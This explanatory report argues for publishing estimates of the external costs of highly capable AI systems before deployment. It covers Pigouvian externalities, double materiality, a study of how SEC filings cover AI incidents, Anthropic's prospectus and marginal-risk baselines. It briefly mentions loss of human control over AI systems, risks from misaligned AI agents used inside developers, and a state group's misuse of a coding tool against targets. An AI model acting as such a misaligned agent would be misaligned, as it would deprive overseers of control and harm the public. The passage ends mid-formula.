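# Disclosing the full costs of highly capable AI systems before they are deployed

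## What a full-cost disclosure is and what it is meant to do

A full-cost disclosure is an estimate of everything the deployment of an AI system will cost, both to the developer and to other people. The developer publishes it before deciding whether to deploy. Deployment means any use of the model, whether by the public, a few selected customers or the developer's own staff. Economists have argued for a century that businesses do too much of what harms others when they don't have to pay for the harm. A full-cost disclosure is meant to address that problem through publication alone, without charging for anything or forbidding it.

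### Private, external and social cost

A private cost is one that the developer or deployer pays, such as chips, electricity, salaries and legal settlements. An external cost falls on people who neither buy nor sell the service and who receive no compensation. The social cost is the sum of the two. When there is an external cost, the price tends to be too low and the output too high, according to the San Francisco Fed's *What is the difference between private and social costs* (2002).

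For example, suppose a company sells an AI service in blocks of a million queries. Each block costs the company $8,000 to run and does $4,000 of damage to outsiders, through air pollution from the power stations that supply the data centre and the hours they spend cleaning up after fraud. The social cost of a block is therefore $12,000. Buyers value the first block at $19,000 and each further block at $1,000 less than the one before. If competition holds the price down to the company's own cost, the company sells twelve blocks, because the twelfth is worth exactly $8,000 to its buyer. Once the damage is counted, sales should stop at eight, because the eighth block is worth exactly $12,000. Blocks nine to twelve are together worth $38,000 to their buyers but cost society $48,000, a net loss of $10,000.

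The best level of damage here is above zero. Eight blocks do $32,000 of harm but are still worth having, provided a dollar lost by an outsider counts the same as a dollar gained by a buyer.

A release is also harder to divide into small steps than the sale of blocks. Suppose the damage rises to $6,000 a block and the only choice is between all twelve blocks and none. The twelve are worth $162,000 to buyers, but their social cost is $168,000. The company would still go ahead, and its customers would be glad, because together they gain $66,000, while outsiders lose $72,000.

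The general argument comes from the British economist Arthur Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). Someone who provides a paid service to a customer may also harm a third person who has no practical way to get compensation. That harm is then left out of the decision about how much of the service to supply. Pigou's examples include a factory that spoils a residential street, a landowner's game preserve whose rabbits overrun the farm next door, and the extra police and prisons that the liquor trade makes necessary. The argument applies even when the harm is known. The factory owner may know all about the neighbours' loss and build anyway, so providing information may not be enough to prevent the harm.

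Pigou also thought it a mistake to count as a social cost the money that owners of old machinery lose to a better production method, because buyers gain as much from the lower price. His examples were canals and gasworks, and applying the argument to displaced workers takes some care. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) accepts that replacing labour is not in itself an external cost. It attributes the external cost to the effects of replacing labour on a large scale: skills lose value in many occupations at once, and governments collect less payroll tax just as more people need support. A disclosure that counted lost wages but ignored the buyers' gain would overstate the social cost, while one that left out the wages would conceal who loses.

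### The kinds of cost and who bears them

Faivre and Cen list eight kinds of harm that AI activity may push onto others. They fall into five groups.

| Kind of cost | What it includes | Who bears the external part | Why it is hard to estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Electricity, water, emissions, discarded hardware | Households and taxpayers near data centres, ecosystems, future users of the same resources | AI's share of a data centre's load is hard to separate from other computing, and local harm depends on the local grid and water supply |
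| Work and livelihoods | Lost jobs, lower wages, lost income for creators, lower payroll-tax receipts | Displaced workers, writers and artists, public budgets | Displacement is hard to tell apart from ordinary productivity growth |
| Misuse and accidents | Cyberattacks, leaks of private data, discriminatory automated decisions | Victims of attacks, infrastructure operators, people wrongly refused a job or a loan | Nobody knows beforehand which capabilities attackers will use, and some victims never learn of the harm |
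| Public information and institutions | False content, time spent checking it, loss of trust | Users, platforms, public bodies | The harm is thin, widespread and hard to trace to any one output |
| Catastrophe | Loss of human control over AI systems, misuse that kills on a large scale | Society at large, future generations | The probability is low and the estimates are speculative |

The developer also pays part of most of these costs, through power bills, safeguards and settlements. Its share of the cost of a catastrophe is bound to be small, because a company can lose no more than it owns and the damage is not limited to that amount.

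No developer appears to have published a disclosure that covers all five kinds. This is hard to confirm, because parts of such an estimate could be scattered across environmental reports, securities filings and system cards (documents in which developers describe a model and its tests). Demands for disclosure also tend to be partial. The United Nations' call for environmental transparency, for instance, concerns resources.

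### What "ex ante" adds

"Ex ante" is Latin for "beforehand", and here it means that the estimate appears while the release decision can still change. An accurate account of the damage published a year after release may help victims or the people who decide on the next model, but it comes too late to change the decision to release this one.

The full costs must be disclosed before deployment, and internal use counts as deployment. An estimate published a week before the public launch is therefore late if the company's own engineers have already been running the model for months. Timing matters most when a release cannot be reversed. Faivre and Cen contrast the harm from electricity demand, which grows with use, with the harm from unrestricted access to powerful models without safeguards, which they treat as irreversible.

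Every figure in a disclosure made before deployment is a forecast. A September 2026 opinion article in The National describes the difficulty in Pigou's terms. People could see factory smoke, identify the chimney and eventually estimate the cost of the damage, whereas the engineers who build the most capable AI models cannot predict everything a model will do. Its full social cost may become known only after deployment. This is a good objection to false precision but a weaker one to disclosure itself, because a developer that releases a model without an estimate is also relying on a guess about the costs, but has not written it down.

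### How disclosure differs from a tax, a liability rule, a licence and a safety test

A tax changes what the developer pays. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010) explains that Pigou's remedy was to charge the polluter a sum equal to the harm to others. In the first version of the example, the tax would be $4,000 a block, and sales would fall from twelve to eight even if no one read a report about the harm. A disclosure leaves the price unchanged, but it can supply the estimate of harm needed to set the tax. Faivre and Cen list the difficulty of estimating external costs among the main weaknesses of corrective taxes.

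A liability rule makes the company pay after the harm occurs, and usually only if a victim can show who caused it. Liability was long the favoured answer. Coase (1960) wrote in *The Problem of Social Cost* that Pigou's approach seemed to have led most economists to want the owner of a smoky factory held liable for the damage. A disclosure does not require the company to pay anyone, although a victim's lawyer may later use it to show that the company had foreseen the harm.

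A developer that has disclosed enormous costs can still release its system unless some other rule prevents it. Under a licence, a public authority makes the release decision instead and can refuse.

Safety tests are the easiest to confuse with cost disclosure because AI developers already publish some of them. A test provides evidence about a system's behaviour, such as how often a model completes a simulated cyberattack. Estimating the cost of real attacks also requires estimates of how many people would try one, how many of them would have succeeded anyway with other tools, and what the victims would lose. Even thorough tests of a model's behaviour don't measure other costs, such as increases in household electricity bills.

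### Financial, impact and double materiality

Companies do not report everything. Accountants call an item material if it matters enough to include, and whether it does depends on whom it has to matter to.

Under financial materiality, a company reports what matters to its investors. That is the usual perspective of a share prospectus, Anthropic's included. Under impact materiality, it reports its effects on people and the environment even if those effects cost it nothing. Double materiality is a duty to report under both rules. The European Union has adopted it in its sustainability reporting standards, whose general part, EFRAG's *ESRS 1* (2026), requires companies to disclose their material impacts on people and the environment together with the sustainability risks and opportunities they face themselves. (EFRAG is the non-profit association that advises the European Commission on these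 standards.)

In the invented example, the $4,000 of damage per block is reportable under impact materiality from the start, if it is large enough. Under financial materiality, it can stay out of the accounts as long as no victim can sue and no regulator or customer objects. If a court then begins to award damages, the same harm immediately becomes financially material.

Double materiality is therefore the natural standard for a full-cost disclosure, but the European version falls short in two ways. Its reports cover a company's financial year rather than a single release, so a model launched in March could first appear in a report the following year. The rules have also become lighter. A directive reduced the number of companies in scope, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2772* (2026) followed, applying from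 the 2027 financial year. Under the regulation, companies are not to report immaterial information, with limited exceptions, and may leave out certain information that could seriously damage their commercial position. A developer might well use that exemption to withhold a cost estimate for an unreleased model.

### Three routes from disclosure to decision

Publishing a cost figure could affect a release in three ways: the people who decide on it may learn something, outsiders may react, or the developer may commit itself through a public promise. Publication does not by itself change the costs anyone bears.

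Learning is the simplest. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that a company with inaccurate information about its product's safety will not invest as much in safety as its customers want. For learning to change a release, the estimate has to contain something the decision-makers did not know, be accurate enough to act on, and reach them before they have committed themselves. They also have to care about the costs it describes. A board interested only in profit would go on selling twelve blocks after reading about the $4,000 of damage, but it would respond to a private cost it had overlooked, such as a probable lawsuit. Askell and colleagues regard the purely profit-driven company as an abstraction and note that employees at technology companies have shown concern about the social effects of their work, so external costs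 may have some influence on a developer's decisions. But learning is mainly a reason to make the estimate. A confidential memo would work nearly as well, and publication helps only to the extent that outside critics find mistakes.

Outsiders can react to a disclosure only if it is published. Askell and colleagues describe a market in which customers refuse a riskier product or pay less for it, provided they can assess the risk. A clear and credible disclosure would give them the information to do so. But customers protect themselves first. Askell and colleagues cite a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens over a brake fault that could have injured pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people in the car. A buyer has a stronger reason to avoid a car that may kill her than one that may kill a stranger. External costs by definition fall on other people, so customers have the least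 reason to react to the costs that a full-cost disclosure adds.

Similarly, most investors will react to a cost when they expect it to fall on the company through a court, a regulator or a loss of reputation. The effect of disclosure therefore depends heavily on courts and regulators, who can use the information only if they have a legal duty to enforce or a power to intervene, and enough time to act before the release.

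The people who might be harmed could in principle bargain with the developer directly, a possibility Coase raised in the same article. Helbling writes that such a bargain requires clear property rights, low costs of reaching an agreement, and no uncertainty or advantage in knowledge on either side. Disclosure can help with the last of these, but it does not organise the millions of people who might each lose a little to fraud, or give them a right that the developer would have to buy.

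A developer might also publicly promise, alongside its estimate, not to release a model whose expected annual harm (the sum of possible yearly losses, each multiplied by its probability) exceeds a stated amount. Breaking the promise would damage the developer's reputation and perhaps expose it to legal claims. For the promise to work, it has to be precise enough for an outsider to tell when it has been broken, someone has to be able to check, and the developer has to lose more than it gains by breaking it.

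Theory gives only indirect support for this route. Helbling notes that bargaining with a polluter is unlikely to work when nobody can verify the precautions it has promised. He is writing about private bargains, but a public promise that nobody can verify has the same defect. Askell and colleagues expect concern for reputation to discipline companies that will deal with the same customers and regulators for a long time. They also expect responsible development to cost a company most when being first to market is worth most, though they allow that this advantage may turn out to be small in AI. If it is large, promises will be hardest to keep in a close race between developers, which is also when outsiders would most want to rely on them.

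The routes can also conflict. A developer that wants to learn from its estimate needs it to be as candid as possible. But if outsiders can punish a high figure, or a published limit can block a launch, the developer has a reason to understate the figure or word the limit loosely. Publishing enough of the assumptions for an independent analyst to redo the calculation gives some protection, but it also reveals more about the model and the business than many developers would like.

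## What securities filings and company reports disclose now

A company preparing a full-cost disclosure can start from documents that AI companies already publish. An annex to the draft *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026) from Partnership on AI, a non-profit that promotes responsible AI, lists the main ones. The table shows what each document leaves out.

| Document | What it contains | What a full-cost disclosure would still need |
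|---|---|---|
| Securities filings | The company's financial performance and risks | Losses to outsiders that never reach investors |
| European sustainability statements | Impacts on people and the environment, and the company's own sustainability risks and opportunities | An estimate for one model, made before its release |
| Model and system cards | How a model works, what it is for, test results, limitations | The likelihood and size of real losses |
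| Voluntary sustainability and AI reports | The impacts and internal controls the company chooses to describe | Whatever the company preferred to leave out |
| Transparency reports | How the company handles user data and enforces its content rules | Most other kinds of cost |
| Incident reports | Failures and unintended harms that have already happened | A forecast |

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must describe their financially material risks in a section of their filings called "Risk Factors", and they can be liable for misleading statements. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

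### Matching incidents to warnings

In 2025, 72% of S&P 500 companies named AI as a material risk, up from 12% two years earlier. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, cite those figures and test whether such warnings cover the harms that AI systems cause. They collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases, dated between January 2016 and September 2026, and 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had provided or deployed a system involved in at least one incident.

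Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic language model, did most of the reading. It assigned each incident one of 24 risk types from the MIT AI Risk Repository and supported every label with a quotation. It then looked for the same 24 types in every passage about AI in the risk sections of the annual and quarterly reports. Only 2,367 of the 7,495 passages mentioned at least one.

To check the model's labels, a human coder labelled 100 incidents and 100 passages. The model's agreement with the coder, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.92 on the incidents and 0.89 on the passages. Those scores are high, but 100 cases spread over 24 types average only about four per type, so the check is weak evidence about the rare types.

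The researchers then looked for each incident's risk type in the filings in force when the incident began and in the company's next annual or quarterly report. A special filing about the incident also counted. They excluded most incidents at this stage, because 6,771 involved no company registered with the SEC. Another 329 lacked a usable filing before or after the incident, which left 1,901.

| Category | Risk type disclosed before the incident | Risk type disclosed afterwards | Incidents |
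|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | Yes | Yes | 845 (44.5%) |
| Eventually disclosed | No | Yes | 99 (5.2%) |
| Dropped | Yes | No | 7 (0.4%) |
| Missed | No | No | 950 (50.0%) |

In November 2024, Alphabet's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Alphabet's filings from before and after the incident both disclosed that type of harm. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, but neither filing disclosed a risk of that type.

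Counting half the incidents as covered is generous, because a vague sentence was enough for a match. For example, Microsoft's statement that "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as a warning about Bing Chat making things up in long conversations. Two language models checked a sample of 94 covered incidents. One found a warning about the same kind of system in 46 cases, and only a general remark or a remark about another system in 43. In the other five, the passage described a different harm.

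Filings also change little after something goes wrong. Among the 845 covered incidents, companies left the relevant passage unchanged in 45% of cases and made changes that added nothing about the risk in another 44%. Across all 1,901 incidents, the company reported what had happened only 33 times. US law may encourage companies to say little. Private investors cannot sue under the main anti-fraud rule over a pure omission, although the SEC can still enforce its disclosure requirements. A company runs a legal risk if it describes something as a mere possibility after it has happened, and the SEC has settled charges of that kind with Facebook and others.

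### Harms to society are almost absent

The 50% average combines very different rates for different kinds of harm. Companies disclosed the risk type for 67% of what Allmendinger and colleagues call "system failures", in which an AI system breaks down, gives false information or is open to attack. Companies disclosed it for 2% of "social system harms", missing 165 of 169 incidents. These harms are disinformation and surveillance, damage to the information ecosystem (as in the Turkish case) and the concentration of power.

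Coverage has improved overall, with the share of incidents missed falling from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But the number missed stayed at roughly 25 to 35 a quarter, while the number disclosed rose from about 20 a quarter in 2021 to about 70. The missed share fell most for discrimination and toxic content that demeaned whole groups of people, from 85% before 2024 to 3% since. For social system harms, it fell only from 99% to 96%.

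Companies seem to have added these warnings because AI was getting so much attention. At the end of 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, 13% of the companies disclosed any AI harm, and by the third quarter of 2026 the figure was 57%. Of the 972 times the researchers found a company starting to disclose a type of risk, only 6% came within a year of a similar incident at that company. Preparers therefore have reason to be wary of treating a competitor's risk factors as evidence of what has gone wrong there.

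A company that lists many kinds of risk will match many incidents by luck. To allow for this, the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within each year and repeated the comparison 1,000 times. Shuffling keeps the overall share of incidents disclosed beforehand at about 45%, because roughly the same risk types are compared with the same filings, but it removes any link between the type of harm and its chance of disclosure. In the shuffled data, companies had warned beforehand of 54% of system failures and 29% of social system harms. The real figures were 62% and 1%. The rate for system failures is modestly above chance, while the rate for social system harms is far too low to be luck.

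The 98% figure for missed social system harms depends on how finely the harms are sorted. When the researchers used seven broad risk domains instead of 24 types, the missed share was 58% for social system harms and 33% for system failures. When they accepted a warning about any AI harm, the shares fell to 33% and 20%. Social harms were worse covered at every level, so the ranking is safer to rely on than the exact percentage. The researchers defend the finer sorting because a broad domain would count a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers as disclosure of damage to the information ecosystem. That seems right for the Turkish newspapers, whose problem had nothing to do with chatbots.

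The study's sample comes from incident databases, which depend on media coverage and over-represent large companies in English-speaking countries. Five companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) account for 76% of the matched incidents. Companies without SEC registration are missing, including OpenAI, which had more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. Deliberate misuse makes up 43% of recorded incidents but only 8% of matched ones, largely because the records often omit the company behind the system. The study is therefore least informative about misuse, which may be among the largest external costs of a powerful model.

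### Who bears the loss in Anthropic's prospectus

A company that wants to sell shares to the public in the United States must first publish a prospectus. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft, and it published the public version on 26 October. Risk factors take up 93 of the public version's 335 pages. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, compares this with 38 of more than 250 pages in rival SpaceX's filing. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts the section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's.

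In one warning, Anthropic writes that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safeguards in place, which would make safety incidents more likely. The passage Ortutay quotes lists regulatory intervention, reputational harm and damage to "our business" as consequences, and only implies that people could be hurt.

Anthropic's warning about insurance bears more directly on the public, although the risk factor itself concerns the company's exposure. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic concedes that it may not be able to insure itself adequately against liability for harm done by its models, and that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe. A single disaster could therefore make the shares worthless and leave victims with nobody to pay them once the company's own money has run out.

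Anthropic warns in a risk factor that it could lose access to electricity and water, partly because of changing public attitudes to data centres, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. The warning covers the risk to the company from public objections, whereas a full-cost disclosure would describe how Anthropic's demand affects other people's bills and water supply.

Elsewhere, Anthropic does mention harm to outsiders. It refers to "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and describes how, in September 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding tool against roughly 30 targets and broke into a few of them. It also expects AI to disrupt the economy more than earlier technologies did and has committed $200 million to studying this with governments, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.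 A preparer could use these passages as a list of hazards but would still have to estimate the losses.

Mills's article calls the warnings some of the most extreme in the history of share offerings. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger. Both can be right, because ordinary prospectuses set a low standard. Anthropic writes mainly about itself, as other companies often do. Allmendinger and colleagues examined 951 incidents whose type of risk appeared in a filing before or after the event. For 365 of them, the relevant passages named only the company as harmed. In the domain of AI safety failures and limitations, this was true of 245 out of 383.

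Anthropic's share sale succeeded despite the warnings. The company priced its shares at $83, above the expected range of $70 to $78, and raised $81.3 billion. Trading opened at $111.50 on 19 November, according to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026). Investors may still have taken the risk factors into account, since the price might have been higher without them and much of their content was already public. Moran also mentions a lawsuit in which advocacy groups accuse Anthropic and other developers of knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm. If it succeeds, shareholders would bear some of the cost of that harm.

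Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI has no public prospectus. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a share offering in 2026, citing the work still needed on safety (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Its president, Greg Brockman, said on 4 November that the company would probably be ready in 2027 (UA.News, *OpenAI may be ready for IPO in 2027, Brockman says*). Until it goes public, OpenAI, one of the companies with the most recorded incidents, has no duty to give the public even the risk disclosures that a prospectus gives investors.

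### Do harms return to the company?

Defenders of financial materiality can reply that a separate duty to report harm is unnecessary, because a company that injures people will sooner or later pay fines, lose lawsuits or lose customers. The harm then matters to investors and belongs in the filings anyway. Allmendinger and colleagues trace this view to the economist Michael Jensen and to Freiberg, Rogers and Serafeim, who in 2020 proposed it as a prediction for others to test.

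If the prediction is right, companies should disclose most where someone can make them pay, and they generally do. System failures damage the company's own product, and companies disclose two-thirds of them by risk type. People who suffer discrimination or a breach of privacy can complain or seek compensation. Over the whole period, companies disclosed fewer than half of these incidents, but a far larger share than of social system harms. Nobody has an obvious claim over a loss of trust in the news, and companies hardly ever disclose it. The defenders seem to be right about how harm gets into the filings, but their conclusion does not follow, because the same mechanism leaves out any harm for which nobody can sue.

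Victims of fraud are identifiable and often know exactly what they have lost, yet companies missed 42% of incidents involving fraud, scams and manipulation. In many of these, a third party misused the system, for instance to run scam advertisements with faked videos on Facebook. US law largely shields platforms from liability for what other people post.

Even when a company bears the full cost of a harm, that cost may be too small to report. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, according to Moran. Suppose a model helped criminals take $100 million from thousands of households and a court made Anthropic repay all of it. The payment would equal 0.3% of that revenue, and an investor might reasonably not care. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest size as one explanation for why Amazon and Apple had seldom disclosed the relevant risk before their systems injured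 workers or failed users.

The study found that of the 1,049 incidents whose risk type a company had not disclosed beforehand, only 99 led to disclosure afterwards. This is weaker evidence against the defence than it seems, because the researchers looked only as far as the next report, which may come within three months, and a lawsuit can take years. The longer record is better evidence, because social system harms have been accumulating in the databases for a decade and companies have barely begun to mention them.

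The study contains no data on what the incidents cost the companies, so it cannot show why a harm went unreported. The harm may have cost the company nothing, the cost may have been immaterial, or the company may have failed to disclose a material cost. A full-cost disclosure would have to include the harm in all three cases.

Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that public authorities could make such harms financially material by fining companies for them. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for prohibited practices. Large fines would probably lead companies to cover more subjects in their filings. But investors would care about the expected fine, which may be much larger or smaller than the loss to the public.

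### Reports written for the public

The alternative is to leave the investor prospectus as it is and require a second document. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) argues that investors got the prospectus as a result of the railway manias, and that AI now needs a second one, a Public Risk Statement, beginning with Anthropic.

Such a statement could use much of the research behind the first prospectus, but it would have to estimate how each risk would affect people outside the company. For the warning about Anthropic's inability to buy enough insurance, the statement would estimate how large a catastrophe's losses could be, subtract what the insurers and the company could pay, and report the remainder as a loss to the victims. For the warning about electricity, it would estimate the effect on local bills. The statement would also have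 to appear before each new release, whereas a company has only one initial public offering.

European double-materiality rules already require some companies to report their material effects on people and the environment, not just information that matters to investors. The current standards cover ten topics, such as climate change, workers and consumers, but not AI. The revised standards don't include AI as a topic either, according to Partnership on AI. A company that finds a material impact outside the listed topics must report it as an "entity-specific" disclosure. Alphabet could in principle report its effect on Turkish newspapers this way, if it fell within the narrower group of companies now covered and judged the effect to be material.

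Companies' judgement of which harms are material may be the weak point. Allmendinger and colleagues regard their results as support for double materiality, but they also cite evidence that companies reporting under the European rules are less likely to treat harm to affected communities as material than harm to workers or consumers. Companies may again be leaving out the people with the least influence over them. Researchers could test this by comparing the European reports with the same incident records.

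Partnership on AI's draft is meant to cover the missing topic. It is voluntary, adds no new definition of materiality, and is designed for use with the existing European and international standards. Its recommendations cover governance, strategy, the management of impacts and risks, and metrics and targets. Companies would describe their effects on the number and quality of jobs, on human rights, and on energy, water and wildlife. They would also explain how they rank harms by how many people are affected, how serious the effect is, and whether the victims can be restored to their previous state.

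Some of the draft's questions would be useful in any full-cost disclosure. They cover how the company weighs the revenue from a particular use of AI against its risks, how contracts divide liability among the developer, its suppliers and its customers, and what thresholds trigger a report to the board or the public. The answers would show whether anyone inside the company is responsible for external costs.

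The draft is less useful for estimating the size of those costs. Partnership on AI accepts that many AI impacts are hard to measure numerically and asks companies to use their best judgement about which metrics to publish. The draft also covers each company as a whole, so a reader might learn about the company's total effect on jobs without learning what the next model is likely to add. A developer could follow every recommendation and still release that model without publishing an estimate of its costs.

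## Deciding which costs count: the decision, the baseline and the people affected

### The decision

A full-cost disclosure, unlike a company-wide report, has to start by identifying the decision it covers. Training, internal use, limited access and public release are separate decisions, and the developer can avoid different costs at each one. Before training, it can still save all the electricity that the training run would use. By the time of a public release, that electricity has already been used. A release disclosure that mixed training in with the other costs would overstate what a delay could save, but one that left training out would leave its cost unreported unless someone had published an earlier estimate. The disclosure should therefore list training on a separate line, marked as already spent.

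Internal use needs its own estimate too. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed the risks from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

Cost estimates also depend on the type of access. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI risk, treats risk as something that can change with deployment conditions. An estimate for release to a few selected customers therefore can't be used for release to the public. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which concerns models that anyone can download, recommends that developers repeat the affected tests whenever they change how they release a model.

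This report uses an invented example from here on. A developer has finished a language model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and it is choosing between two release plans. Under the first, the public can use the model for twelve months and sends it one billion text requests a day, or 365 billion in all. Under the second, only vetted defenders, such as the security teams of hospitals and software companies, can use the model for the first six months. They look for flaws and repair them before attackers can use the model to find the same ones. The public then gets access and also sends one billion requests a day.

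Under both plans, the developer keeps the model on its own servers and can withdraw it. The disclosure covers the twelve months after the decision, so the staged plan includes only about 183 billion public requests. Giving defenders access is itself a deployment, so the developer has to publish the disclosure before either plan begins.

### The baseline

The cost of a release is the difference between the world with it and the world without it, so the developer has to describe what would happen without the release. Suppose attackers would use the model to cause $600 million of losses in a year of public access if nobody else offered anything similar. Six months of public access would cause $300 million of losses, but the defenders' repairs would cut that by a third, to $200 million.

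Now suppose three rivals are about to release equally capable models. Attackers need only one, so each model after the first adds $10 million of losses. The three rivals' models would cause $620 million of losses, and the developer's model would bring the total to $630 million. The staged plan would add $5 million, because defenders could already use the rivals' models and the developer's model would be public for only half the year.

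| Baseline | Losses under the baseline | Reported cost of immediate public release | Reported cost of the staged plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody releases such a model | $0 | $600 million | $200 million |
| The developer follows the staged plan, and no rival releases | $200 million | $400 million | $0 |
| Three rivals release similar models at once | $620 million | $10 million | $5 million |

The three figures for immediate release suit different decisions. A legislature deciding whether the public should have such models at all needs something like the $600 million figure. A board choosing between the two plans needs the $400 million figure, unless the rivals really are about to release, in which case waiting would save only $5 million.

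There is a good argument for measuring marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what already exists. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* considers an open model's added risk minimal if the model only repeats what people can already do cheaply with other tools. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also recommends that policymakers concentrate on marginal risk, but it compares AI with earlier technologies such as search engines. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) similarly uses a baseline in which attackers use no language models. Under these last two baselines, a model's reported cost doesn't shrink when a rival releases a similar model.

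When every developer uses a baseline that includes its rivals, most of the harm goes unreported. In the example, each of the four developers can truthfully report $10 million of losses, for a total of $40 million, although their models together cause $630 million.

Some companies' safety policies have allowed this kind of comparison. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 referred to marginal risk relative to competitors. Under Meta's framework at the time, a model reached the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that model. On a literal reading, if two companies released identical models capable of causing the same catastrophe, neither model would meet the threshold. Williams and colleagues note that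 it is unclear how Meta applied the definition.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* expects one developer's marginal risk to be only three to ten times lower than the total, since there are only three to ten leading developers. The author replies that it can be much lower. If three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does so is 99.2%. Without one of them it is still 96%, so each can report a marginal risk of 3.2 percentage points.

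The result depends on the very high starting risk. If each of the three developers has a 1% chance of causing disaster, the total risk is 2.97%, and removing one developer lowers it by 0.98 percentage points, almost that developer's full 1%. "Others would do it anyway" is therefore a poor excuse when the risks are small and independent. Arithmetically, the excuse is strongest when disaster is already close to certain, or when one model gives attackers nearly everything they need.

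Even for misuse, the small marginal figure needs evidence. Williams and colleagues list three conditions for it: attackers must know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. They doubt that all three usually hold. Accidents differ from misuse because they increase with the number of people exposed. If 800 million of the 1 billion daily requests would otherwise have gone to equally risky rival models, the release adds 200 million risky requests a day. Electricity use should also be counted net of what the rival models would have used.

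Small increases can also add up to a large one. If each new model raises losses by 5% over the previous level and every developer considers 5% acceptable, ten releases raise them by 63%. For this reason, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns against using existing models as the only baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers do not consistently specify which baseline they use, and recommends that they do. Percentages alone are a poor way to report the increase, since, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out, 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks.

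### Keeping the total in view

The simplest remedy is to publish both the $630 million figure for the four models together and the $10 million figure for the developer's own addition. One company can do this without waiting for the others, and readers can see how much the smaller figure depends on the rivals. (In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk if it ever lowered its safeguards because of a competitor.) The developer still has to estimate what its rivals' models can do. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies have the information for this, since companies find even their own models hard to assess.

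A public body could instead publish one total for the industry, based on confidential information from all four developers. That would be the best figure for deciding whether to hold back the whole class of models, which no single developer can do. But it would not help a board choose between releasing now and waiting.

The developers could also divide the $630 million in harm among themselves, with equal shares of $157.5 million each. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker who has been employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each owner can say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold every owner liable. Shares are useful for deciding who pays into a compensation fund, but they are misleading as forecasts, because losses would fall by only $10 million if one developer withdrew. Dividing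 the harm is harder when the models differ in capability or popularity, because each developer will favour the rule that gives it the smallest share.

Developers should at least publish both figures. They should also name the rival models, their expected release dates and the evidence for those dates. Otherwise competing developers could each justify a release by guessing what the others will do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes how companies could all behave recklessly in this way. The total matters even more for loss of control over AI systems, because there may be no pre-AI baseline to subtract.

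### Dividing costs among companies and over time

Several companies may contribute to the same cost. The developer trains the model, a deployer builds it into a product, and a third company may own the data centre. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find little guidance on where one company's responsibility ends when systems combine parts from several suppliers.

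Carbon accounting has rules for deciding which emissions count, but they are designed for companies rather than individual releases. Scope 1 covers direct emissions from what a company owns, Scope 2 covers the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 covers the rest of its supply chain. According to *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (2025), a developer that runs its own data centre reports the electricity for training and answering requests under Scope 2 and the manufacture of the hardware under Scope 3. Under the rules in *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), most business customers report their share of the same emissions under their own Scope 3. The power station's owner reports the emissions from generating the electricity under Scope 1. Each company can then see what it might reduce, but anyone who adds the three reports together will count the same tonne from the power station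 three times.

The Green Software Foundation's standard separates a provider score, for developing and training a model, from a consumer score, for using it. Even with this split, scoring requires data from other companies. The foundation reports that one organisation ran its software on someone else's hardware and knew how much data passed through the system but not how much power the hardware used.

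For a release disclosure, the developer should count each cost once, whichever company owns the equipment, and then show who controls that cost and who pays it. If a deployer connects the model to a payment system without human checks, the deployer may be mainly responsible for the resulting losses, but the developer should still include them in the total if it could foresee that use.

Training raises a different problem, because it happens once and the requests continue for months. Bashir, Grimaldi and colleagues, in *Amortizing AI Training Carbon Footprint*, start from a simple rule: divide the emissions from training by the number of requests the model will serve over its life. Training's share of the emissions per request is then

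T / (T + N × c),

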